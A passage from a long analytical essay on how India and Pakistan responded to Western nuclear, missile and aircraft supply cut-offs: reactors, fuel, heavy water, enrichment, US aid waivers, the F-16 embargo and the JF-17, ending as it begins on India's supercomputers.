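India bought both boiling-water and heavy-water reactors. The American company General Electric built two boiling-water reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. They joined the grid in 1969 and ran on enriched uranium from the United States. Canada agreed in 1963 to supply a 200 MW heavy-water reactor in Rajasthan, and in 1966 a second one. The model for both, Douglas Point in Ontario, did not enter service until 1967, so the design was unproven when India bought it. According to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), a reprint of a 1996 report by the Canadian anti-nuclear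 campaigner David Martin, Canada's state reactor company gave India the design information for free. Indian content was 55 per cent in the first unit and 75 per cent in the second.

India intended to build heavy-water reactors itself before other countries denied it technology. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, India chose this type in 1964 because it needed no enrichment and because Indian industry could make its pressure tubes, though not the heavy steel vessel of a boiling-water reactor. India ordered two more heavy-water reactors for Madras, in 1967 and 1971, to build on its own. By 1974 it also had a fuel factory at Hyderabad and the Canadian drawings.

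Canada suspended nuclear shipments and cooperation four days after the test. The two governments then spent two years negotiating over safeguards, the international inspections meant to confirm that nuclear material stays in civilian use. India would accept them only at the two Rajasthan reactors, and in May 1976 Canada permanently ended cooperation.

The United States went on shipping fuel to Tarapur after the test, but a 1978 law required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. In 1982 the United States agreed to let France take over as Tarapur's supplier.

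### Building reactors without Canada

The second Rajasthan reactor was half-built when the Canadian staff stopped work. It entered service in 1981, fifteen years after India had ordered it. According to the order and start dates in Bratt's *CANDU or CANDON'T* (1998), the first Rajasthan unit and the first Canadian reactors in Argentina and South Korea took ten or eleven years, while Pakistan's took seven and Romania's took eighteen. If the second Rajasthan unit had taken ten years, it would have been ready in 1976, so the cut-off probably delayed it by about five years.

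The two Madras reactors took even longer, 17 and 15 years from order to service. Because of problems with their cooling systems, the operator then ran them at around 170 MW instead of 220 MW until it refitted them in the early 2000s. Some of the delay would have happened even with Canadian help, since Indian factories were making many of the parts for the first time.

Losing contact with the Canadian designer may also have delayed India's switch to a better alloy for pressure tubes. Early Canadian reactors used Zircaloy-2, which becomes brittle and stretches in service, and in 1983 a tube made of it burst at the Pickering plant in Ontario. Canada's later reactors used a better alloy. According to DiaNuke, India kept using Zircaloy-2 until its tenth power reactor, Kakrapar 2, which joined the grid in 1995. Even without Canadian contact, though, Indian engineers could have read about the problem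 in the technical literature.

Indian engineers got better at building reactors. From Narora (1989) onwards they used a standard 220 MW design, and four of these units joined the grid within twelve months in 1999 and 2000. They then enlarged the design to 540 MW. The first of the larger units, at Tarapur, achieved criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) five years after the first concrete was poured, seven months ahead of schedule. According to the World Nuclear Association, the two larger units cost about $1,200 per kilowatt and could compete with imported coal.

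India's load factor (output as a share of what the reactors would produce at full power all year) was among the lowest in the world until the mid-1990s, then rose from 60 per cent in 1995 to 85 per cent in 2001–02. India was still under supplier restrictions at the time, so this rise is probably the best single piece of evidence for the self-reliance view. However, some foreign help had resumed by then. Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Canada quietly restarted assistance in 1989 through an association of reactor operators. Martin believes that India would otherwise have had to shut the two Rajasthan reactors, though he campaigned against the trade and so had reason to stress Canada's role.

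| Project | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MW of heavy-water reactors | 2000, later moved to 2020 | 2,400 MW in 2002; 6,460 MW in 2026 |
| Tarapur 4 and 3, 540 MW each | early 2006 and early 2007 | in commercial operation September 2005 and August 2006 |
| First four 700 MW reactors | all by 2017 | on the grid in 2021, 2024 and 2025; the fourth still under construction |
| Kudankulam 1, Russian-supplied, 1,000 MW | 2008 | on the grid in October 2013 |
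| Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, 500 MW | 2010 | first criticality in April 2026 |

Denial was not the only cause of these delays. India began building the 700 MW reactors after the 2008 exemption, when it could buy foreign parts and advice, yet they fell much further behind schedule than the 540 MW units it had built in isolation. The imported reactor at Kudankulam was also more than five years late, partly because Russian equipment arrived out of order and partly because of local protests.

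### Heavy water

India had only one small heavy-water plant when Canada withdrew. It had ordered larger ones from French and West German firms before the test, but they started late and ran badly. An explosion in December 1977 shut the Baroda plant months after it opened, and the Talcher plant did not start until 1985.

India therefore sought heavy water abroad. The Soviet Union sold it some in the late 1970s, on condition that international inspectors monitor its use. Norwegian investigators later found that a West German dealer had diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water to India in 1983. The Indian government did not publish production figures, so it is hard to tell how large the shortfall was or how many reactors it delayed.

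The heavy water shortage eventually ended. The audit *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2008) found that India had stockpiled enough heavy water for all the reactors it planned up to 2020. In 2013–14 India exported about $16 million worth to France and the United States. The early plants never became a success, though. The audit *Chapter 3 Department Of Atomic Energy of Report No.2 of 2018* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2018) criticised the authorities for wasting Rs 68 crore on maintenance because they were slow to close the Talcher plant and to dismantle the Baroda plant, which had already closed.

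### Fuel for Tarapur and for the test breeder

India never became self-sufficient in enriched fuel for Tarapur and bought it from new suppliers instead. France and China supplied it in the 1980s and 1990s, and Russia from 2001. In late 2004 Russia refused further deliveries in deference to the NSG, but it relented in March 2006. Technology denial changed who supplied the two reactors and made the supply less certain, but the reactors kept running.

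India did develop a substitute for foreign fuel for its Fast Breeder Test Reactor at Kalpakkam, near Madras. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it burns. India based this small reactor on a French design and expected France to supply enriched uranium, but France did not supply it after the 1974 test. Indian scientists developed a mixed uranium-plutonium carbide fuel and first made it in 1979.

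The reactor started in October 1985, and ten years later it was still running only at low power. The fuel performed well, and by 2010 some of it had delivered 155 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne, about 22 times as much as the fuel in India's heavy-water reactors. But the larger breeder that India built next uses oxide fuel, and India's planners want metal fuel after that, so the carbide fuel mainly served to get around the French refusal.

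### The uranium shortage

India's heavy-water reactors depended on Indian uranium ore, most of it low-grade. They ran at 80 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 and 50 per cent by 2007–08. During the five-year plan that ended in March 2007, India raised their capacity from 2,400 to 3,580 MW, but their annual output fell from 16,814 million to 16,030 million kilowatt-hours. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India put the total loss from the fuel shortage at 21,845 million kilowatt-hours, more than a year's output, and valued it at Rs 5,986 crore.

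The auditors blamed bad planning rather than a lack of ore. India had identified 107,268 tonnes of uranium and needed about 101,600 tonnes to run 10,000 MW of reactors for forty years. This comparison somewhat overstates the usable supply, since by the auditors' own figures only 71,159 tonnes were worth mining. But their criticism of the planning is hard to dispute. The state mining company had planned to produce only 46 per cent of the fuel the reactors would need between 2001 and 2008. New mines take 10 to 15 years to open, and local opposition and late applications for environmental clearance had delayed mining at the better deposits.

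In August 2000 a committee of the Department of Atomic Energy predicted a fuel shortage from 2003–04. The department nevertheless obtained approval for four more home-built reactors, at a cost of Rs 6,354 crore, without specifically telling the cabinet that they would lack fuel. It later told the auditors that it had gone ahead deliberately, to keep its skills and its suppliers' factories from decaying.

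The uranium shortage also arose partly because the reactors were running better. According to the department, stocks were satisfactory until 2000. The low load factors of earlier decades had probably hidden how little uranium India was mining, since reactors that run badly use little fuel.

India's planners created the uranium shortage, and the supplier restrictions made it more damaging by keeping India from buying what it lacked. India bought uranium abroad as soon as it could.

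### What changed after 2008

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from the rest and opened them to international inspection. Those reactors could burn imported uranium, while the uninspected ones had to rely on Indian ore.

India signed contracts within months. The Lok Sabha's *Fuel for Atomic Plants* (2011), a minister's written answer, lists 300 tonnes of uranium concentrate from France, 2,000 tonnes of natural-uranium pellets from Russia and 2,100 tonnes of concentrate from Kazakhstan. By December 2011 India had spent about Rs 1,400 crore on these imports, less than a quarter of the value of the electricity lost in the shortage. In 2010 India signed a nuclear pact with Canada, its ninth since the opening, according to Sidhartha's *India,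 Canada sign civil nuclear pact*. The first Canadian uranium arrived in December 2015, 41 years after Canada's suspension.

Output rose quickly. The figures below up to 2001–02 come from *Declining generation* (2011), a compilation of official data by the campaign group SANDRP. Later output figures come from ministers' replies to parliament, chiefly the Lok Sabha's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2013).

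| Year | Installed capacity (MW) | Output (million kWh) | Output per MW (million kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 2,720 | 19,475 | 7.2 |
| 2006–07 | 3,900 | 18,801 | 4.8 |
| 2008–09 | 4,120 | 14,927 | 3.6 |
| 2009–10 | 4,340 | 18,831 | 4.3 |
| 2011–12 | 4,780 | 32,455 | 6.8 |
| 2012–13 | 4,780 | 32,863 | 6.9 |

Between 2008–09 and 2012–13, the output of India's nuclear reactors rose 2.2 times while their capacity grew by only 16 per cent. In 2013–14 the reactors ran at 83 per cent of capacity, according to the Lok Sabha's *Growth in Atomic Energy Sector* (2015).

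Imported uranium was only part of the reason. Operators had shut three reactors for long refits in 2007 and 2008 and later restarted them, so 2008–09 is an unusually bad year to measure from. India also opened new mines and an ore-processing mill. But a comparison of reactors in the same years suggests that fuel mattered most. The Lok Sabha's *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009) gives load factors for April to November 2009, when Rajasthan's unit 2 had switched to imported uranium and units 3 and 4 had not. Unit 2 ran at 85 per cent, the other two at 65 and 55. Unit 2 had just been refitted, so the comparison is imperfect, but the same pattern held across the country. The Lok Sabha's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012) reports nine reactors on imported fuel running at their rated capacity, while the ten on Indian fuel had averaged about 67 per cent in 2011–12.

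The reactors on Indian fuel caught up later. Four reactors had switched from Indian to imported uranium in 2010–11, which must have left more Indian uranium for the rest. The Department of Atomic Energy (2023) told parliament that Indian mines could supply all eight reactors still outside inspection. In 2024 the four reactors at Kaiga ran at 93 to 103 per cent of their rated capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Reactors in India*.

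The exemption did far less for construction. In 2007 India's prime minister called a target of 20,000 MW by 2020 "modest" and thought foreign cooperation could double it. By 2011 the target for 2032 had reached 63,000 MW, most of it from imported reactors. India now has 8,780 MW. None of the reactors it has switched on since 2008 came from a foreign sale that the exemption made possible. The two Russian units at Kudankulam go back to a 1988 agreement. Russia has since started building four more there, but American and French companies have not started any. A 2010 Indian law that could make suppliers pay for accidents deterred them.

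### The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor in 2026

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, also at Kalpakkam, is part of a nuclear power plan that the physicist Homi Bhabha drew up for India well before the test. The plan starts with heavy-water reactors, moves to breeders that run on the plutonium those reactors produce, and ends with reactors that run on thorium, which India has in abundance. The denial gave India another reason to follow the plan, since breeders get far more energy from scarce uranium.

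Construction of the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam began in 2004, and the reactor was due to start in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) puts the cost at Rs 8,181 crore, more than twice the original estimate. Operators began loading fuel in March 2024, and the reactor achieved first criticality on 6 April 2026, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026).

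A reactor can reach criticality without producing electricity. In May the operator told regional grid officials that it planned to start supplying power in stages from December 2026, according to official minutes reported in DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation ahead of Kalpakkam PFBR launch* (2026). In a reply to parliament on 5 August, reposted by Aviation & Defence Universe (2026), the government announced no milestone beyond first criticality and referred to "further power operations" to come.

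It is unclear how much of the sixteen-year delay was due to technology denial. Breeders have run late and over budget in most countries that tried them, largely because their liquid-sodium coolant reacts violently with air and water. Only Russia operates large ones today. The Telegraph India's *India takes second leap towards energy security as Kalpakkam reactor achieves criticality* also makes this comparison.

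### Self-reliant or small?

Goswami argues that technology denial built India's strength, while the World Nuclear Association holds that exclusion from trade hampered India's civil nuclear power until 2009. These views are compatible because Goswami's is about what India can make and the Association's is about how much electricity India got.

India designs and builds heavy-water reactors of up to 700 MW, makes their fuel elements and exports heavy water, but it is not self-sufficient in uranium. In 2017, 14 of its 22 reactors, with 4,380 MW of its 6,780 MW of nuclear capacity, depended on imported uranium. Domestic uranium met the needs of the other eight partly because imports supplied those 14.

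It is more doubtful that denial made India self-sufficient sooner. India had chosen a reactor it could copy ten years before the test, and had also ordered the Madras units before it. Losing Canada as a supplier surely strengthened India's commitment to home-built reactors, but it also removed the people who could have helped India learn faster. South Korea ordered its first Canadian reactor in 1973 and kept its access to foreign suppliers. By 2009 its state power company was signing an agreement to study building reactors of Korean design in India. South Korea was an American ally with a faster-growing economy, so the comparison is not conclusive, but buying abroad clearly did not stop it from learning to build reactors.

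India's nuclear programme is small for more than one reason. The fuel shortage, which held output below its 2001–02 level for eight years, is the effect that can be traced most confidently to denial. It is a reasonable guess that denial also delayed the second Rajasthan reactor by about five years, and it probably caused some of the delay at Madras. But nuclear power supplied about 3 per cent of India's electricity in 2002 and supplies 3.1 per cent now, eighteen years after the exemption, although total output has nearly tripled. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee still thought that India was adding capacity far too slowly to meet its target of 100,000 MW by 2047, and it asked for protected funding.

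After foreign denial ended, construction did not speed up nearly as much as would be expected if denial had been the main constraint. Funding problems, local opposition and the liability law all slowed the work, as did the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which kept private companies from owning or running nuclear plants. Parliament replaced the Act only in December 2025.

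## Pakistan after the nuclear, missile and aircraft cut-offs

Pakistan also lost its reactor supplier because of India's 1974 nuclear test. Canada responded to the test by asking its reactor customers to accept stricter inspection terms, and Pakistan, like India, refused. France then withdrew from a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant. The United States cut off aid over that plant and later over uranium enrichment, and in 1990 it withheld 28 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan still ended up with reactor fuel, enriched uranium, nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a new fighter. Most of this relied on designs and parts from other foreign sources, although Pakistani officials call it self-reliance. Pakistan's own contribution is easiest to see in the reactor fuel, the least sensitive of these items.

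### Fuel for the Karachi reactor

Canadian General Electric built the 137 MW heavy-water Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) under a May 1965 contract, and the Canadian government lent most of the money. *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian, 2000) notes that Pakistan had no input into the design or construction and imported nearly all the equipment. India, by contrast, supplied more than half the content of its first Rajasthan reactor.

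In December 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, spare parts and technical help for the KANUPP reactor and cancelled the sale of a $3.5 million fuel factory. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission finished its own factory in 1977, so soon that some of the work had probably begun before the cut-off. According to Salim, Ahmed and Butt in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*, Pakistani fuel first went into the reactor in July 1980 and filled the whole core by August 1990. Canadian fuel was still in use more than thirteen years after Canada stopped sending it, partly because the reactor ran so little.

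The table gives the reactor's energy availability, the share of its maximum output that it could deliver. The averages are calculated from yearly International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures that Mian reprints. The periods follow the commission's division of the plant's history.

| Period | Canadian support | Average energy availability |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–77 | until December 1976 | 41% |
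| 1978–83 | none | 12% |
| 1984–89 | none until mid-1989 | 23% |
| 1990–95 | resumed | 40% |

Shabbir, who was in charge of nuclear fuel at the commission, gives the official view in *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities*. He writes that no shutdown since 1980 was due to a lack of fuel, blames the embargoes for the bad years from 1978 to 1983, and calls the plant's record "quite successful" under the circumstances. If he is right about the fuel, the reactor ran at only 6 to 18 per cent between 1980 and 1983 most likely because it lacked spare parts and people who knew the design. Making the fuel therefore solved only part of the problem that Canada's withdrawal had created.

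Mian puts more of the blame on poor management. KANUPP's lifetime availability to 1997 was 28.6 per cent, and among reactors of the Canadian type only Rajasthan 1 did worse. But Rajasthan 1 also had an early version of the design and lost Canadian help, while the later Canadian reactors in Argentina and South Korea had availabilities of about 85 per cent, so bad management can't be the whole explanation. Pakistani staff raised KANUPP's availability to 43.5 per cent in 1986 without Canadian help, but they couldn't keep it there, and a large spill of heavy water shut the reactor for months in 1989.

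Shabbir reports a record availability of almost 86 per cent for 1995, while the IAEA figure for that year was 42 per cent. His number seems to measure how much of the time the reactor was fit to run, so it does not account for the low power at which the reactor ran.

Canadian help resumed in mid-1989 through the same association of reactor operators that had started helping India. In 1991 the association agreed to manage a safety project at KANUPP, for which Pakistan later approved $32 million, about half the original cost of the plant. Canada's nuclear regulator thought it unwise to keep running the reactor. Mian suspects that Canada helped anyway because an accident in Karachi would have damaged the reputation of Canadian reactors everywhere.

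Without the denial, Pakistan would probably still have had a fuel factory at about the same time, since Canada had agreed to sell it one. But denial probably led Pakistan to make more of the factory's inputs itself. Shabbir writes that foreign restrictions on zirconium-alloy tubing, which holds the fuel, endangered supply, and that Pakistan opened its own plant for the alloy in 1993. The "Pakistani" core of 1990 therefore presumably still used imported alloy.

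Home-made fuel also made the KANUPP reactor harder to inspect. In late 1981 the IAEA told its board that it could no longer certify that nobody had diverted used fuel from the reactor, because Pakistan could now make fuel that inspectors had not counted. Pakistan accepted extra monitoring equipment, and the agency could certify the reactor again in early 1983.

### The French reprocessing plant

In 1973 Pakistan opened talks with a French company to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel so that it can go into new fuel or weapons. Pakistan signed a contract in October 1974. By then its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons, after India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war. The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show how the United States worked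 to stop the sale.

The first approach, which the State Department proposed in April 1977, was to buy off Bhutto's government with fighter aircraft, economic aid and help in financing a French power reactor. President Carter was sceptical, and in July the army deposed Bhutto. In September the administration cut off development aid without announcing it. France meanwhile proposed changing the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. General Zia-ul-Haq, the new ruler, refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and by May 1978 they had decided to withdraw.

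Pakistan announced the cancellation that August. By then it had received mostly blueprints. French civil engineers were still working on the site in November and keeping their government informed, according to *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978), a US State Department cable to the embassy in Paris.

This denial probably held better than the other three. China was the obvious second supplier, but its ambassador gave assurances that it would not build the plant, and the State Department found them credible. Joseph Nye, an American official, told a senator that Pakistan was unlikely to finish the French plant but could build a smaller, less efficient one. The CIA thought even a crude one could take five years. Pakistan was still building a plutonium production reactor at Khushab in the early 1990s.

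The CIA concluded in April 1978 that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". It assumed Pakistan would use plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on enriched uranium.

### The enrichment programme

Uranium enriched well beyond the level of reactor fuel can be used in weapons. Pakistan's enrichment programme started from designs that the metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole from URENCO, a uranium enrichment company in the Netherlands. Dutch officials suspected him of spying as early as 1975, three years before France withdrew. The loss of the French plant therefore did not create the programme, though it must have made enrichment more important.

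Pakistan bought much of the equipment abroad, and many of the parts it wanted had ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 British customs officers noticed a pattern in the purchases. Britain and the United States then ran a secret diplomatic campaign to stop them, which the National Security Archive (2011) documented in a second collection. The campaign came late, and a US intelligence report of January 1979 judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its progress. When the American envoy Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials that November to take a tougher line, he found little enthusiasm.

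Pakistan's own work was still considerable. The stolen designs were incomplete, and Khan's staff had to solve some engineering problems themselves. British officials acted too late to stop Pakistan from getting one type of electrical equipment, which it soon learned to copy. But a decade later the programme still needed some foreign supplies. In 1982 American diplomats had evidence that Pakistani agents in several countries were trying to have weapon components made for them. In July 1987 US customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy supplies for the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

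The export controls may have delayed Pakistan's nuclear programme by a few years. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that American officials in the 1980s believed the controls could delay it. A baseline for measuring the delay is harder to find. In December 1975 US intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have a device as early as 1978 if it got a reprocessing plant. In June 1981 State Department analysts thought that Pakistan could probably build a device but would not have enough material for a test before 1983. The gap of about five years suggests a delay, but the 1975 estimate gave the earliest date technically possible, and it gave similar dates for Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil, none of which built a bomb.

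### Waivers

Two American laws tied aid to nuclear behaviour. The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology outside international inspection. The Glenn amendment of 1977 covered reprocessing and, later, nuclear tests. Both allowed exceptions, and the United States suspended and resumed aid to Pakistan several times.

| Period | US aid to Pakistan |
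|---|---|
| September 1977 to October 1978 | cut off over the French plant |
| October 1978 to April 1979 | available again after France withdrew |
| April 1979 to about 1981 | cut off over enrichment |
| 1982 to October 1990 | paid under waivers |
| October 1990 to September 2001 | mostly cut off under the Pressler Amendment |

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the second cut-off, because Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Within two weeks the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration and Congress then agreed a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment, and a six-year package worth $3.2 billion followed, as Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan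 keep nuclear option* recounts from American papers. The U.S. Code's *22 USC 2375* gives the Soviet presence in Afghanistan as the reason for arming Pakistan.

In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted the president to certify each year that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies won a weaker version, sponsored by Senator Larry Pressler. It required the president to certify only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that aid would reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Reagan certified this in 1986 and again after Pervez's conviction in 1987. A few months before the 1986 certification, the head of the US arms control agency had written that Zia "has lied to us again". Congress let the Symington waiver lapse in 1987, then renewed it for two and a half years. When Reagan exempted Pakistan from the aid ban in January 1988, Glenn called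 the decision "a severe blow to nuclear nonproliferation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*.

Officials who defended the waivers believed that a close relationship would give Pakistan something to lose, and that cutting Pakistan off would remove its last reason for restraint. They had also lowered their aim from stopping enrichment to preventing a test, and Pakistan did not test until May 1998, after India had. In a 1995 analysis reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Pakistan and the F-16's* (1995), Pressler countered that Pakistan made its biggest nuclear advances when American aid was at its highest. He counted eight special waivers by Congress and about $5 billion in aid.

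Pressler is right about the timing, but the waivers did not end the technology denial. The aid laws withheld money and conventional arms. The separate effort to stop foreign suppliers from selling enrichment equipment continued, intensively at least in the early 1980s. The waivers removed the penalty for getting around that effort. They also gave American officials a reason not to look closely, since a frank answer from Zia would have forced them to stop the aid.

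### The F-16s and the Pressler Amendment

In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H.W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The resulting cut-off blocked the delivery of 28 F-16s. Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, and American military credits had financed the other 11. Fair (2011), in *The U.S.-Pakistan F-16 fiasco*, calls the F-16 the most important aircraft in Pakistan's air force and its most likely means of delivering a nuclear weapon.

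This denial was incomplete. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that State Department lawyers had decided the law did not restrict commercial arms sales, and that the department had been allowing them since October 1990 without telling several of the members of Congress who had worked on the amendment. By Pressler's own account, American companies could still get licences to export spare parts for the F-16s that Pakistan already had, so it could keep those aircraft flying even though it had lost the new ones.

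Pressler credited his amendment with persuading Pakistan to stop producing highly enriched uranium, which $5 billion of aid had failed to do. He also saw no evidence that the sanctions had driven Pakistan to rely more on nuclear weapons. He had reason to defend his own law, and his second claim is doubtful because Pakistan was acquiring another means of delivering nuclear weapons at the time. In the same speech, he cited press reports that Pakistan had received key components for the Chinese M-11 ballistic missile within the previous three months.

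### Missiles from China and North Korea

Pakistan's missile programme began before the Pressler cut-off, and it had announced tests of its short-range Hatf missiles in February 1989. But the loss of the F-16s gave missiles a larger role, and Pakistan found foreign sources for them fairly quickly. Outside analysts generally trace its solid-fuel missiles to Chinese technology and the liquid-fuel Ghauri, first tested in April 1998, to North Korea's Nodong. Khan's network also supplied North Korea with nuclear technology, so a trade of nuclear for missile technology is plausible.

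Pakistan now makes missiles at home and has developed longer-range ones, such as the Shaheen III. Recent American sanctions are evidence of what it still imports. In October 2023 the US State Department sanctioned three companies in China for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme (*United States Sanctions Entities Contributing to Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, 2023). It sanctioned three more Chinese companies and one in Belarus in April 2024, and a Chinese research institute and several companies that September. BIS, the US export-control office, has also put some of the same suppliers on its Entity List.

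In December 2024 the United States sanctioned the missile programme's state agency, the National Development Complex, and three private companies in Karachi. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Sanctions on Four Entities Contributing to Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* (2024), the agency had tried to acquire special vehicle chassis for launching missiles and equipment for testing them. If that is correct, Pakistan was still seeking launcher chassis and test equipment abroad more than thirty years after its first missiles.

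The sanctions freeze any American property of the listed bodies and bar Americans from dealing with them. This probably has little effect on a Pakistani weapons agency or a Chinese company that sells mainly to other countries. The day after the December sanctions, Jon Finer, the US deputy national security adviser, called Pakistan's missiles an "emerging threat" to the United States, according to TRT World's *Pakistan developing missiles that could hit US*. He described increasingly sophisticated technology, including equipment for testing much larger rocket motors.

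Pakistan's Foreign Ministry called the sanctions discriminatory and said earlier ones rested on "mere doubts and suspicion without any evidence whatsoever". The published notices name the companies and kinds of goods, but the intelligence behind them is secret, so outsiders cannot check the case for the sanctions.

The dispute continued under the next US administration. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Pakistan's work on long-range missiles could eventually lead to intercontinental ones. Daily Pakistan's *US Intelligence Chief sounds alarm over Pakistan’s expanding Missile capabilities* adds that Pakistan's existing missiles have ranges under 2,800 km, and quotes the analyst Michael Kugelman, who warned against overreacting because Gabbard had listed Pakistan alongside several other countries. The Express Tribune's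 *Islamabad rejects allegations over missiles* (2026) carried another Foreign Office rejection in July, but it is weak evidence of a new dispute because its wording is almost identical to that of December 2024 and it does not name the American official concerned.

### The JF-17

Pakistan's other substitute for the F-16, the JF-17, took much longer. China's aircraft industry began developing this light fighter with Pakistan in the 1990s. It first flew in 2003, and Pakistan formed its first squadron in 2010, twenty years after the cut-off. By then the United States had already restored Pakistan's access to the F-16. It lifted its nuclear sanctions in September 2001 because it wanted Pakistan's help after that month's attacks, and in 2006 it agreed to sell Pakistan new F-16s.

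The JF-17 has gone well as an industrial project. The state factory at Kamra makes 16 to 25 a year, and the fleet is now about 200, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan’s Fighter Jet Momentum Highlights Urgent Need For India To Accelerate TEJAS* (2026). That article argues for spending more on India's own fighters, so it may overstate how well Pakistan's are doing, but foreign orders suggest that the aircraft is competitive. Azerbaijan began receiving JF-17s in 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Azerbaijan Reveals JF-17 Deliveries*. In October Somalia agreed to buy some in a deal valued at about $900 million, according to Axadle's *Somalia Procures JF-17 Fighter Jets in Deal With Pakistan*.

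Pakistan builds the JF-17 but depends on Russia for its engine, the RD-93, and on China for much of its technology. Indian Defense News counts "sanction resilience" among the aircraft's selling points, which is fair for American sanctions but not for a Russian or Chinese refusal to supply. Engine supply has also held back India's comparable fighter, the Tejas. Airframes are ready, but the American manufacturer had delivered only six of 99 engines by June 2026.

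### Building at home or changing supplier

Pakistani officials describe the nuclear programme as a response to embargoes. Shabbir writes that Pakistan built its fuel plants "to undo the effects of world embargoes", and Siddiqui and Qureshi, in *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*, describe Pakistan's response at Karachi after Canada left as one of resolve. This account fits the supply record much better for some of the replacements than for others.

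| What suppliers refused | What Pakistan used instead | Foreign sources | Pakistan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian fuel and support | Home-made fuel and some spare parts | Canadian technical help again from 1989 | Fuel from 1980, zirconium alloy from 1993 |
| French reprocessing plant | No plant of similar size in the 1970s or 1980s | French blueprints | A plutonium reactor, under construction in the early 1990s |
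| Enrichment equipment | Kahuta plant | Designs stolen in the Netherlands, parts bought in the West | Construction, operation, copies of some equipment |
| F-16s | Missiles and the JF-17 | China, North Korea and Russia | Manufacture and later development |

Pakistan responded to the cut-offs mainly by changing supplier. In the two cases that mattered most for its security, enrichment and the means of delivering weapons, it first obtained a foreign design and then learned to make it. It also changed supplier for power reactors, from Canada to China. World Nuclear News' *Pakistan plans fuel testing facility* notes that Pakistan imported the fuel for its first Chinese reactor as well.

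Kahuta is the best evidence for the officials' view. "Changing supplier" is a slightly odd description of what Pakistan did, though, because no government or company agreed to sell it an enrichment plant and it relied on theft and disguised purchases. Pakistan still had to build and run the plant, which the CIA had not expected because its analysts considered the country's technical skills "rudimentary" in 1978. This was a real industrial achievement, but it depended on a foreign design and on Western companies that kept selling parts. A state with neither would have needed much longer.

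The record shows little sign that denial helped Pakistan develop these capabilities sooner. Bhutto's decision to seek weapons and the theft of the enrichment designs came before all four denials. The zirconium plant is the most likely exception, because Pakistan would have had little reason to make the alloy if it could have kept importing it. The JF-17 may be another. If the F-16s had arrived, Pakistan would have had better aircraft in the early 1990s and perhaps less interest in a joint project with China, although it would still have needed a cheap replacement for its older fighters.

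Denial changed whom Pakistan depends on. In June 2026 it was reportedly close to becoming the first foreign buyer of China's J-35 stealth fighter, under an initial arrangement for up to 40 aircraft. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan set to enter Stealth era* describes this as part of a growing reliance on Chinese combat aircraft. After three decades of work on the JF-17, Pakistan still looks abroad for its most advanced fighters, as it did when it ordered the F-16s.

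## India's supercomputers after the Cray refusal

In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it first asked for, but sold it a smaller model. India built its own supercomputer within three years, using imported processors. In the popular version of this story, the sale is left out and the Indian machine is 28 times as fast as the Cray, but that figure comes from a comparison of two other machines.

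### What India asked for and what it got

India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Weather models repeat the same calculation for thousands of points in the atmosphere. Vector supercomputers suited this work because their fast, custom-built processors could apply one operation to a long row of numbers. Cray Research, an American company, led the world in making them. The best computers in India in 1988 had theoretical speeds of less than 10 megaflops (10 million arithmetic operations per second), according to Patnaik's survey *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* (about 1995).

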